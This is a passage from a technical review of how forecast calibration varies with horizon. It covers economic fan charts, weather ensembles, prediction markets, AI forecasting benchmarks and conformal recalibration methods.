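| 80% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| 98% | 97.1% | 99.7% |

Extreme outcomes were still about as common as the models predicted, and extremely low ones were about twice as common as predicted. Narrowing the whole distribution to correct the 80% interval would therefore have made the outer quantiles worse. The same pattern could arise if the intervals were much too wide for some countries and too narrow for others.

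At one month, 21.5% of outcomes in Hungary fell below the 10% quantile, which Zens and Bijak attribute to political decisions by the Orbán government. The share was 19% in Austria and only 4% in France. The EU figure of exactly 10.0% is therefore partly due to errors cancelling between countries.

Zens and Bijak fitted 57 versions of the model and reported coverage for whichever one had the best continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) in each country at each horizon. They chose these versions using the same forecasts that they then checked for calibration, which probably makes the calibration look better than it is. The chosen version also changes with the horizon, which weakens the comparison between horizons because the rows of the table don't follow a single model.

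### Central bank and survey forecasts

The Bank of England's early fan charts had a similar problem. *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, the first evaluation of the charts, found that the inflation forecasts were well calibrated for the current quarter but less so for one year ahead. Another version of the study found that the charts widened too quickly with horizon and that the Bank had overestimated the risk of inflation exceeding its central forecast.

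UK inflation was unusually stable in the first years of the charts. Intervals that were too wide for those years might have been about right for a period that included the 2021–2022 surge. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) describes the inflation charts as relatively well calibrated and the GDP growth charts as less so.

In 2005, Elder and colleagues found that the Bank's GDP charts did not capture the risks to growth at very short horizons. The Bank widened the charts as a result of their work, which also looked at data revisions. Dowd found the same problem at short horizons in 2008, but his results at longer horizons depended on which vintage of the GDP figures he used. Revisions plausibly explain the weakness at short horizons. When a forecast is about the current quarter, little economic news is still to come, so later changes to the published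 figure can account for much of the error. A year ahead, the same revisions are small compared with other sources of error.

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has a long record of probability forecasts, but they are hard to sort by horizon. Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2024) explain in *From Fixed-Event to Fixed-Horizon Density Forecasts* that the panel forecasts growth and inflation for the current and next calendar years, so the horizon for a given year shrinks with each quarterly survey. First-quarter and fourth-quarter forecasts both cover the current year, but by the fourth quarter forecasters already know most of the outcome.

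A short calculation shows how much narrower her distribution should be. Average growth for a year, compared with the year before, depends on growth in the first quarter with a weight of 1, in the second with ¾, in the third with ½ and in the fourth with ¼. Suppose the surprises in each quarter are independent and equally large. At the first survey all four are still to come, and the standard deviation of annual growth is

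$$\sqrt{1^2 + 0.75^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.25^2} \approx 1.37$$

times that of one quarter's surprise. By the fourth survey only the last term is left, and the standard deviation is 0.25. A forecaster who was calibrated in the first quarter must therefore narrow her distribution by more than 80% over the year. If she only halves its width, her 80% intervals will capture practically every outcome.

In 2014, Clements compared the uncertainty that panel members stated in their distributions with the actual size of their forecast errors. The panel members overestimated uncertainty at short horizons and underestimated it at horizons of a year or more. By contrast, the intervals from the asylum models and the early fan charts were well calibrated at short horizons but too wide at longer ones.

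### Inflation models that did better at one year

"Inflation-at-risk" models forecast the quantiles of inflation, so that a central bank can see the risk of deflation or of very high inflation. *Momentum Informed Inflation-at-Risk* (Szendrei and Bhattacharjee, 2024) tested four such models on US data from 1973 to 2022. The models were first fitted to 100 quarters of data, and then forecast inflation one quarter and one year ahead each time another quarter was added.

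At the one-quarter horizon, the PIT distributions of all four models were outside the confidence bands around the diagonal at the low quantiles. The paper's proposed model was almost perfectly calibrated from the median upwards. At the one-year horizon, the models were generally better calibrated, and only the proposed model was outside the bands, at the very lowest quantile.

This does not prove that forecasts are easier to calibrate at a year than at a quarter. For the longer horizon, Szendrei and Bhattacharjee forecast average inflation over four quarters, not inflation in the fourth quarter, so the target changes with the horizon. Averaging smooths out brief falls in inflation, which may be what the models missed at one quarter. The roughly 100 yearly forecasts also overlap and cover only about 25 separate years, so a calibration error of the same size would be harder to detect. Szendrei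 and Bhattacharjee offer the bands only as general guidance, because the method behind them assumes a fixed-length estimation window and their window kept growing.

Rossi and Sekhposyan had earlier tested many models of US output growth and inflation, using normal distributions. One of their tests rejected calibration for a wide set of models, particularly at short horizons. A simple average of the models' distributions was fairly well calibrated for output growth a year ahead. For inflation, the best results came one quarter ahead, from weighting the models by their probability given the data. The PITs were more often correlated over time at the one-quarter horizon, but their distribution was more likely to change over the years at the one-year horizon.

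The tests may explain some of this, since the one that rejected mostly at short horizons, Berkowitz's, is unreliable when forecasts overlap. The results still count against the expectation that a model that is miscalibrated one quarter ahead must be more miscalibrated one year ahead.

### Weather ensembles

Weather centres usually express uncertainty by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The members of this *ensemble* are close together at first and spread apart as the forecast goes on. If the ensemble is calibrated, the actual weather should behave like one more member. For M members, this means that

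$$\text{mean squared error of the ensemble average} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right) \times \text{average variance of the members}.$$

In an ensemble with 50 members, the typical error should be only about 1% larger than the typical spread. Meteorologists compare the two at each lead time, their term for the horizon. A spread well below the error means the ensemble is overconfident.

Physical ensembles are often most overconfident in the first days, especially for temperature and wind near the ground. One reason is that a model forecasts the average over a grid box several kilometres wide, while a thermometer measures the temperature at one point. From the first hour, hills, buildings and local cloud create differences that the ensemble members don't include.

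Suppose this local error has a standard deviation of 1°C at every lead time, and that the ensemble is otherwise perfect and has many members. The spreads in the table are invented, but the coverage is calculated from them using the normal distribution.

| Lead time | Spread of the ensemble | Actual error | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5°C | 1.12°C | 43% |
| 3 days | 1.0°C | 1.41°C | 64% |
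| 7 days | 2.5°C | 2.69°C | 77% |

Coverage improves greatly over the week, even though the forecast gets much less accurate and the ensemble still leaves out the same 1°C of local error. That omission matters less as uncertainty about the weather grows. If the evaluator instead compares the ensemble with gridded estimates of the weather, most of the local error disappears, and coverage at short lead times can look much better. An evaluation therefore has to state which kind of observation it used.

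AI ensembles need the same check, and the result depends on how the model was trained. A model trained to minimise squared error blurs details it can't predict. Running it from slightly different starting conditions tends to produce members that stay too close together, so this kind of ensemble can become more overconfident as lead time increases. Newer AI ensembles are trained to produce varied forecasts directly, for example by minimising the CRPS of a group of members. Such training penalises the wrong spread, but only at the lead times it includes.

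### How far the records can be compared

Two kinds of fault can explain much of the variation. An error that is equally large at every horizon, such as a data revision or the difference between a grid box's average temperature and a thermometer reading, harms calibration most at short range. A wrong assumption about how fast uncertainty grows is hard to detect at short range but causes the most miscalibration at long range. A forecaster with both faults may be best calibrated at intermediate horizons, which a check of only the shortest and longest horizons would miss.

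In the larger studies, the coverage of 80% intervals changed moderately between the first and last horizons. The changes in the simulations ranged from a fall of 7 percentage points to a rise of 4, and coverage for asylum applications rose by 9 points. These figures are averages over many series or countries, so the changes in a single series may be larger.

The data and period can matter more than the horizon. *Foundation or Formula* also tested automatic ARIMA on two sets of real monthly data, forecasting up to 18 months ahead. Its 80% intervals contained 78% of outcomes for 1,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition, and 91% for 101 US economic series between January 2025 and June 2026. This 13-point difference is more than three times as large as the drop in the same method's coverage between the first and last blocks of the 48-step simulation. All 101 economic series were forecast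 from a single origin, so a calm or turbulent 18 months could have moved most of them together.

A single episode can affect calibration results most at long horizons, because they contain the fewest separate periods. The asylum study has 100 forecasts per country at six months but only about 17 six-month periods that don't overlap. If calibration at the longest horizon looks much better or worse than at the others, the evaluator should first check whether one episode, such as the pandemic, produced most of the difference. Repeating the comparison without that episode takes little work and shows how much the result depends on it, though not which result will hold in future.

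## Checking event probabilities by time to resolution

Many forecasts give a single probability that an event will happen, such as a ceasefire before June. The horizon is the time from the forecast to the question's *resolution*, when the answer becomes known. Since that time can be any length, the evaluator sorts the forecasts into bands, such as under a week, one to four weeks and over four weeks. In each band, events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time.

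### Reliability diagrams and the Brier score

A *reliability diagram* shows calibration across all probabilities at once. The evaluator groups the forecasts in a time-to-resolution band by their stated probability, then plots the share of events that happened in each group against that probability. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's probabilities are too extreme, so events she gives a low probability happen more often than she forecast, and events she gives a high probability happen less often. An underconfident forecaster's probabilities are too close to 50%, which reverses the pattern.

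The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, split it into three terms, following Murphy (1973). If a forecaster gives the probability $f_k$ to $n_k$ of her N events, a share $\bar{x}_k$ of those happen, and a share $\bar{x}$ of all N happen, then

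$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k-\bar{x}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{x}_k-\bar{x})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The reliability term measures miscalibration and is zero if every point lies on the diagonal. The resolution term, which is unrelated to time to resolution, improves the score when forecasters separate likely events from unlikely ones. The uncertainty term depends only on the events.

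Suppose a forecaster assigns a 70% probability to each of 100 short-range events and 100 long-range events, and 80 of the short-range events and 60 of the long-range events happen.

| Band | Events that happened | Reliability | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short range | 80 of 100 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Long range | 60 of 100 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Pooled | 140 of 200 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

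The pooled diagram has one point, exactly on the diagonal, although both bands are off by 10 percentage points. The pooled Brier score is still the average of the two bands' scores, so it includes their miscalibration, but the pooled decomposition counts that miscalibration as uncertainty about the events.

The reliability term is the same for both bands because it squares the errors, which hides their direction. Comparing the actual Brier score with the score the forecasts would have if they were perfectly calibrated, which is the average of f(1 − f), shows the direction. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* plots this comparison for Metaculus forecasts. In the example, the perfectly calibrated score is 0.21. The short-range forecasts scored lower, so they were underconfident, and the long-range forecasts scored higher, so they were overconfident.

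Chance alone also makes the reliability term positive. If a calibrated forecaster spreads 100 independent forecasts evenly over ten probabilities from 5% to 95%, her reliability term will average about 0.017, which is larger than the term for either band in the example. With 1,000 forecasts, it would average about 0.0017. Long-range bands usually contain fewer questions, so they tend to look worse calibrated even when they aren't.

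### Questions that can resolve early

A question such as "Will a ceasefire begin by 31 December?" can resolve yes on any day, but it can usually resolve no only at the deadline. An evaluator who scores only the questions that have resolved so far therefore includes the early yeses and leaves out the questions still open, many of which will resolve no.

The next table shows how large the effect can be. At the start of every month for two years, a forecaster receives 100 new questions and correctly gives each a 20% chance. The risk is constant over each question's life. At the end of the two years, the evaluator scores every question that has resolved by then.

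| Time from question to deadline | Share of resolved questions that resolved yes |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% |
| 6 months | 22% |
| 12 months | 26% |
| 18 months | 36% |

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated at every horizon, but she seems to underestimate risk more and more as the horizon grows.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found the same effect in a simulation and then looked for it on Metaculus. Of 2,018 resolved events, only 35 had a scheduled date that was still in the future when he collected the data. Including them raised the frequency of yes by 1.47 percentage points at a given forecast probability. His remedy is to keep only questions whose scheduled date has passed, even if that means discarding known answers. The wait can be long. For example, the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake probabilities for California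 in 2008, and an evaluator can't score them properly until 2038. If the survey had given a probability for each year, the evaluator could already have scored the years up to now.

For the same reason, the evaluator should measure the horizon to the deadline, not to the actual resolution date, which nobody knew when the forecast was made. If a by-date question resolved three days after a forecast but months before its deadline, it almost always resolved yes. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* takes one of its three snapshots three days before the actual resolution. It also drops markets that lasted less than a week, which removes some of the markets that resolved yes fastest.

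Early resolution can change the forecasts themselves as well. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider a forecaster who receives her score as soon as the question resolves and prefers early rewards to late ones. If she believes that an event has probability p, of which a part e is the chance that it happens early, and she values an early reward 1 + r times as much as a late one, the Brier score gives her an incentive to report

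$$\frac{p + e\,r}{1 + e\,r}.$$

With p = 50%, e = 20% and r = 0.5, she would report about 55%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in tournament data that forecasters respond to this incentive. The incentive makes forecasts too high, while scoring too soon makes them look too low, so the two effects can partly cancel. Filtering by scheduled date removes only the effect of scoring too soon.

### Comparing like with like

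Short-range and long-range questions are often about different subjects. Markets on presidential elections often open a year ahead, but markets on a single day's temperature rarely do. The share of yes answers also varies by subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) reports that it was 24% for weather and 41% for sports on the US exchange Kalshi. To isolate the effect of horizon, an evaluator should compare forecasts made at different times on the same questions, or at least compare horizon bands within one subject.

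Forecasts on one question share its outcome, so a hundred daily forecasts on an election aren't a hundred independent tests. Different questions can also be linked. For example, only one candidate can win a Senate seat. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) sorted 1,787 markets into 597 groups of linked markets, drew ten prices from each group, and resampled whole groups to compute confidence intervals. Drawing the same number of prices from each group kept a few heavily traded events from dominating the result.

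### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents can be read as a 70% probability. Page and Clemen studied markets on the exchange Intrade, most of which lasted between one month and about two years. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The prices were too close to 50 cents, and this bias was larger when more than 100 days remained before resolution.

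Page and Clemen explain this by the cost of waiting. Suppose traders want a 10% return for tying up their money until the event. At a price of 80 cents, a buyer must believe the probability is above 88%, while someone betting against the event puts up only 20 cents and need only believe it is below 78%. More buyers than sellers stay away, so the price falls towards 50 cents. For unlikely events, the reverse happens and the price rises. The explanation is incomplete, because in the model nobody would buy above 91 cents, and people did. Intrade also paid interest on large balances, which should have reduced the bias.

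Le examined Kalshi and a second exchange, Polymarket, up to the end of 2025, using 353 million trades. He measured calibration with the regression

$$\text{logit}(\text{probability of yes}) = a + b\;\text{logit}(\text{price}), \qquad \text{where } \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If a is near zero, prices are calibrated when b = 1, too close to 50% when b is above 1, and too extreme when b is below 1. The table gives b on Kalshi for some of his time bands.

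| Subject | Last hour | 1–2 days | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

With a = 0, a 70-cent price would mean a probability of about 64% for weather in the last hour and 81% for sports more than a month ahead. Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, the slope b rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 beyond a month. Page and Clemen's two figures for Intrade correspond to slopes of about 1.2 and 1.4, so long-range prices were underconfident by similar amounts in two very different datasets.

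But a contract's subject matters at least as much as its horizon. One to two days ahead, b ranged from 0.82 for finance to 1.52 for politics, a wider gap than the average change in b from the shortest horizon band to the longest. After allowing for trades on the same event, Le estimates that about half of the variation in these slopes is noise. The data also include only contracts that had resolved, so those that resolved yes early may be over-represented among the long-dated contracts. That would mostly raise a and probably affect the slopes less.

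*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) uses the prices of nearly certain contracts to estimate how much traders discount a payment at each horizon. It then divides other prices by this discount factor to see whether calibration then depends less on horizon. On Intrade, this adjustment would have helped with likely events but not unlikely ones, because it raises every price and Intrade's low prices were already too high.

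### Experts forecasting 5 to 25 years ahead

Tetlock and colleagues have one of the very few records of forecasts that reach decades ahead. In 1988 and 1997, they asked a total of 47 people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders, including secessions. All the outcomes were known by 2022.

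| Topic and horizon | Share that happened | Average forecast minus that share (points) | Brier score | Brier score from always forecasting that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | +2 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | +6 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | −3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | −1 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
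| Borders, 25 years | 23% | −3 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The Brier scores get worse at longer horizons, but so do the scores from always forecasting the share of events that happened. Much of the worsening reflects that more events happen in 25 years than in five. The average forecasts show no steady trend with horizon, but they are only a rough check because errors of opposite sign cancel. The reliability term was only 0.002 to 0.003, but Tetlock and colleagues report it only for all three horizons together. A low value was also easy to get, since 65% of the forecasts were 0% and most of the events never happened.

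The 25-year nuclear result depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Iran was on both lists, so if it had also become a declared nuclear power, the share would have been 17% instead of 12%, and nearly all of the six-point overestimate would have disappeared. Tetlock and colleagues give a confidence interval of 3 to 8 points, but it seems to reflect differences between forecasters, which doesn't measure how much the result could have changed if history had gone differently.

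An evaluator can check whether forecasts for different horizons are consistent on the day they are made, without waiting for outcomes. If a risk is constant, a 10% chance in five years implies 19% in ten and 41% in 25. Most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their later forecasts by too little to match this. That doesn't prove they made an error, because the risk may not be constant.

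### AI forecasters

Developers often test AI forecasters on past events because the outcomes are already available, but the model may have access to those outcomes too. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) limited its news searches to articles published before each question was created, but some later articles got through. Telling a model to ignore what it has learned about the outcomes doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses and outside work, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were only told to ignore this information.

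Leakage can also make long-range forecasts look too good. Suppose a model's training data end in June and the test questions resolved in September. A simulated forecast from August is a genuine one-month forecast, but one from March is six months ahead in name only. The training data include news from April to June, so its real horizon is three months.

Live tests avoid this problem. The largest is *ForecastBench*, which scores AI systems on new questions as they resolve and compares them with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. On questions taken from prediction platforms, Cassi's system ranked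 above superforecasters.

The evidence comes mostly from short horizons. A system joins ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits forecasts, and a preliminary one after about ten days. Questions run from a week to ten years ahead, but those that have resolved are mostly the shortest, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in spring 2026. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this claim, but newly submitted long-range forecasts can't have resolved yet. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, on different questions, so comparing systems with them relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute warns that this adjustment grows less reliable over time.

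Some of a forecaster's skill on platform questions may come from the platform itself. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, reliably beat the market price they had been given. If a system mostly copies that price, a reliability diagram of its forecasts shows the market's calibration.

Metaculus's tournaments show the same rapid progress. Professional forecasters beat teams of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with one of the competing AI companies and compares the results to exhibition matches. The Cup is seasonal, so its results are also mainly evidence about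 forecasts over weeks and months. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concluded that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how much worse it does on other kinds.

These rankings measure accuracy, and there is less evidence on calibration alone. Metaculus found that recalibrating bots' yes-or-no forecasts from two quarters improved their Brier score by 0.016, so the forecasts were noticeably miscalibrated, but that figure pools all horizons. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) separates forecasts by time to resolution and finds that some models beat the market at longer horizons, while the market was most accurate close to resolution. However, it plots only the Brier score, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference is due to calibration.

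### Several years ahead

Nobody yet knows how well calibrated markets, people or AI systems are over several years. Le's longest band is "over a month", which groups a contract with five weeks left with one that has two years left. Current AI systems have no five-year record, and none could be complete before 2031. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that experts and superforecasters answered in 2022 and that resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate, but that doesn't show whether either was calibrated.

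Older predictions are of little use. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that many were too vague to score or depended on information that is no longer available.

An evaluator needs about 170 independent questions with a 70% forecast to have an 80% chance of noticing that such forecasts come true only 60% of the time. That is a lot, but not impossible. However, long-range questions are seldom independent. Alexander notes that both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. His example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. A single miss is compatible with good calibration, but many questions about the next five years depend on the same trend, so the forecasts could all turn out too low together.

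## Correcting forecasts horizon by horizon

When forecast intervals miss the outcome too often, a forecaster can use earlier forecasts and their outcomes to correct the intervals without changing the model. This is called *recalibration*. The simplest methods learn one correction for all horizons, which removes the error the horizons share but not the differences between them.

### Relabelling the quantiles

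Isotonic recalibration, which Kuleshov and colleagues proposed in 2018, treats the stated probability as a label that may be wrong. It has three steps:

1. For each stated level, find the share of past outcomes at or below the quantile.
2. Use isotonic regression to join these shares into a curve that never falls as the level rises.
3. Give each new quantile the level that the curve shows for it.

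Suppose 18% of past outcomes fell below a forecaster's 10% quantile and 82% fell below her 90% quantile. The method relabels these as her 18% and 82% quantiles, so her 80% interval becomes a 64% interval. To issue a true 80% interval, she inverts the calibration curve to find the stated levels whose quantiles had 10% and 90% of past outcomes below them. If her errors are normal, these levels are about 3.6% and 96.4%.

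Many models don't output quantiles as extreme as 1%, and isotonic regression has no good way to extend the curve beyond the levels it was fitted on. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, Decker and Tresp fitted maps on the levels from 10% to 90% and applied them to the 1% quantiles of four models. With isotonic regression, the average pooled coverage error at the 1% level rose from 0.077 to 0.103. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth two-parameter curve, reduced it to 0.039. Within the fitted range, the choice of method hardly mattered, because all the methods estimate the same curve.

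### Why one map cannot serve every horizon

The forecaster discussed earlier has 80% intervals that capture 92%, 84%, 76% and 68% of outcomes at four horizons. Her pooled coverage is exactly 80%, so a map fitted to all the horizons together would leave her intervals unchanged. The table shows the effect of changing all their widths by the same percentage, assuming normal errors.

| Change to every interval | Coverage at horizons 1, 2, 3, 4 (%) | Average error (points) |
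|---|---|---|
| None | 92, 84, 76, 68 | 8.0 |
| 9% wider | 94, 87, 80, 72 | 7.4 |
| 29% wider | 98, 93, 87, 80 | 9.4 |
| 27% narrower | 80, 70, 61, 53 | 14.0 |

The second row is the best she can do, because widening the intervals helps the last two horizons but makes the first two worse, and narrowing them does the reverse.

Decker and Tresp proved a general limit. Whatever single map a forecaster uses, the average PCE afterwards is at least half the original horizon gap (the error that pooling hides):

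$$\mathrm{PCE}_{\text{avg}}^{\text{after}} \ge \frac{\Delta_H}{2}.$$

In the proof, A and B are the total over-coverage and total under-coverage at one quantile level, summed over the horizons. A single map replaces that level with another, the same one for every horizon. If the new level is higher, no quantile moves down, so every horizon that covered too much still does so by at least as much, and the total error is at least A. If the new level is lower, the same argument shows that the total error is at least B. The total error is therefore at least the smaller of A and B. The horizon gap is twice that smaller amount, divided by the number of horizons and averaged over the levels, so the error that remains, averaged the same way, is at least half the gap.

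The limit can be far below what a map can achieve. A forecaster with coverage of 80%, 76%, 72% and 68% has no horizon gap, so the theorem rules nothing out. If she widens all her intervals by 14%, her coverage becomes 86%, 82%, 78% and 74%. The pooled error falls from 6 points to zero, but the average error falls only to about 4. Her horizon gap rises from zero to 4 points even though her forecasts are better, because the errors left after correcting the shared error have opposite signs and cancel when pooled.

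### The test on 42 datasets

Decker and Tresp saw the same pattern in 14 time series foundation models. For each of the 42 dataset configurations with at least 50 forecast windows, they fitted one isotonic map per model on the earliest fifth of the windows and tested it on the rest. The pooled PCE fell by 37% and the average PCE by 19%, while the horizon gap rose by 24%.

The correction helped most for models with a large error common to all horizons. Pooled error fell by 51% to 62% for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, compared with 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. For Moirai-Large, the average PCE fell by only 0.5%. The worst-horizon PCE never fell by more than 18%, and it rose for four of the 14 models.

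Recalibration improved calibration in one test on Seattle traffic data and worsened it in another. On daily data, the 90% intervals from Chronos-2 contained 77% of the later observations before recalibration and 91% after. On hourly data, where Moirai-Small's errors had opposite signs at different hours, recalibration raised the average PCE on the later windows from 0.105 to 0.117.

### Split conformal prediction

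The obvious remedy is to fit a separate correction at each horizon, as weather services already do. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models (2025)* describes an operational system, IMPROVER, that calibrates its probabilities separately for each lead time. IMPROVER gets enough data by pooling all the grid points, which an economist with a single inflation series can't do.

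*Split conformal prediction* needs only point forecasts and their past errors. To make a 90% interval for twelve months ahead, the forecaster takes n past twelve-month forecasts that she did not use to fit the model and sorts their absolute errors from smallest to largest. She picks the error with rank 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, and the interval extends that far on either side of the new forecast. With 99 past errors, she uses the 90th smallest.

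The method works if the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when grouped with the 99 old errors, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old one. The errors needn't be normally distributed, and the model needn't be right. If the forecaster already issues intervals, she can instead record how far each outcome fell outside its interval, counting the distance as negative if the outcome fell inside. She then moves each end of the new interval outward by the same quantile of these distances, or inward if that quantile is negative.

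The errors used to correct a horizon must come from that horizon. Errors usually grow with the horizon, so a quantile taken over the errors from all horizons would make the near intervals too wide and the far ones too narrow.

Exchangeability rarely holds in a time series. Errors from the past year usually resemble the next error more than those from twenty years ago do, and a structural change can make the whole record misleading. Errors from overlapping forecasts are also correlated, so they contain less information than the same number of independent errors. He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, derive bounds on how far coverage can differ from its target under these conditions. The bounds allow for dependence in the series and overlap between forecasts, but require the series to be stationary, so they don't cover structural change.

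### Adjusting the level after each hit or miss

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, drops the assumption of exchangeability and reacts to results instead. Let α be the share of misses the forecaster wants, $a_t$ the share she aims for when making the interval for period t, and $m_t$ equal to 1 if that interval misses and 0 if it doesn't. For one-step forecasts, the rule is

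$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t),$$

where γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the target by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. After one miss she therefore aims for 5.5% misses and uses a higher quantile of her past errors, which widens the next interval. Nine hits bring the target back to where it was.

At longer horizons, this feedback arrives late. An economist who forecasts next December's inflation at the end of this December won't know whether her interval missed until a year later. By then she has issued eleven more twelve-month intervals without that information. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse the rule

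$$a_{t+h} = a_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t).$$

For forecasts h steps ahead, the correction rule splits into h interleaved sequences, each of which is an ordinary one-step rule. With monthly forecasts made twelve months ahead, for example, one sequence contains only the January intervals and updates once a year.

The split shows how much the delay weakens the guarantee. With the values above, the target can't fall below −0.045, because an interval with a target of zero or less is infinitely wide and can't miss. The target starts at 0.10, so it can fall by at most 0.145. Each miss beyond the planned number lowers it by 0.05, so one sequence can have at most 2.9 excess misses. Over 120 months, this could put the miss rate at a one-month horizon up to 2.4 percentage points above the planned rate. A twelve-month horizon has twelve sequences, so its miss rate could be up to 29 points too high. Actual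 results should usually be much better than this worst case, but ten years of data is too little for the guarantee to be very useful at twelve months.

The effect of the delay depends on how long conditions last. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which dependence in the errors fades. This ratio explained the quality of the intervals well in simulations with first-order autoregressive errors, but explained much less when the series switched between regimes.

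### Results with separate corrections

*Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2024) gives each horizon its own adaptive target and adjustment speed, with a coverage guarantee at each one. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (Wang and Hyndman, 2024) introduces AcMCP, which also uses the overlap between forecasts. Errors at neighbouring horizons share shocks, so past errors help to predict the next one. AcMCP includes this prediction when it adjusts each end of the interval separately. In the long run, its coverage is at least the nominal level at every horizon, even if the prediction is poor.

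In simulations and on data for electricity demand and spending on eating out, AcMCP often gave narrower intervals than a version that did not account for the overlap, with similar coverage. The advantage was clearest at longer horizons. It did not always hold against a competing adaptive method, but Wang and Hyndman had tuned that method's adjustment speed on the test data, which favoured that method. *conformalForecast (2026)* documents an R package that implements these methods.

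*Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* describes a method that keeps the latest 200 errors for each horizon, along with a separate adaptive target and bias estimate. If a model forecasts about 4 units too low after a jump in the series, ordinary adaptive intervals have to widen on both sides to cover the gap. The method also shifts the centre of the interval to correct for the bias, which in one example reduced the average width from 8.67 to 5.50 with the same coverage.

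The experiments covered horizons of 1, 5, 12 and 24 steps. The main measure was the Winkler score, which is the interval width plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside the interval, so lower is better. When the level and volatility of a simulated series both jumped, the bias correction improved the score by 32% for a regression model that had not been retrained. The correction made almost no difference for a random-walk model, which adapts to a new level by itself.

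The score got worse on all three real datasets, by 6%, 8% and 15%. The differences were not statistically significant, but each dataset had only eight runs. The main results also average coverage over the four horizons, so errors at different horizons could have cancelled out.

### Correcting whole trajectories

Correcting each horizon separately leaves out what happens at the others. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction Intervals Over Trajectory Ensembles* (Li, Menacho and Rodríguez, 2025) links the corrections for models that output simulated paths. Its method, CP-Traj, draws a band around each path, so the prediction for one horizon can consist of several separate intervals. The usual adaptive rule gives a single target at each horizon, while CP-Traj allows a range around that target, and this range narrows over time. CP-Traj then chooses the targets for all horizons together, to keep the share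 of misses over the whole forecast close to the intended level without making the bands too wide.

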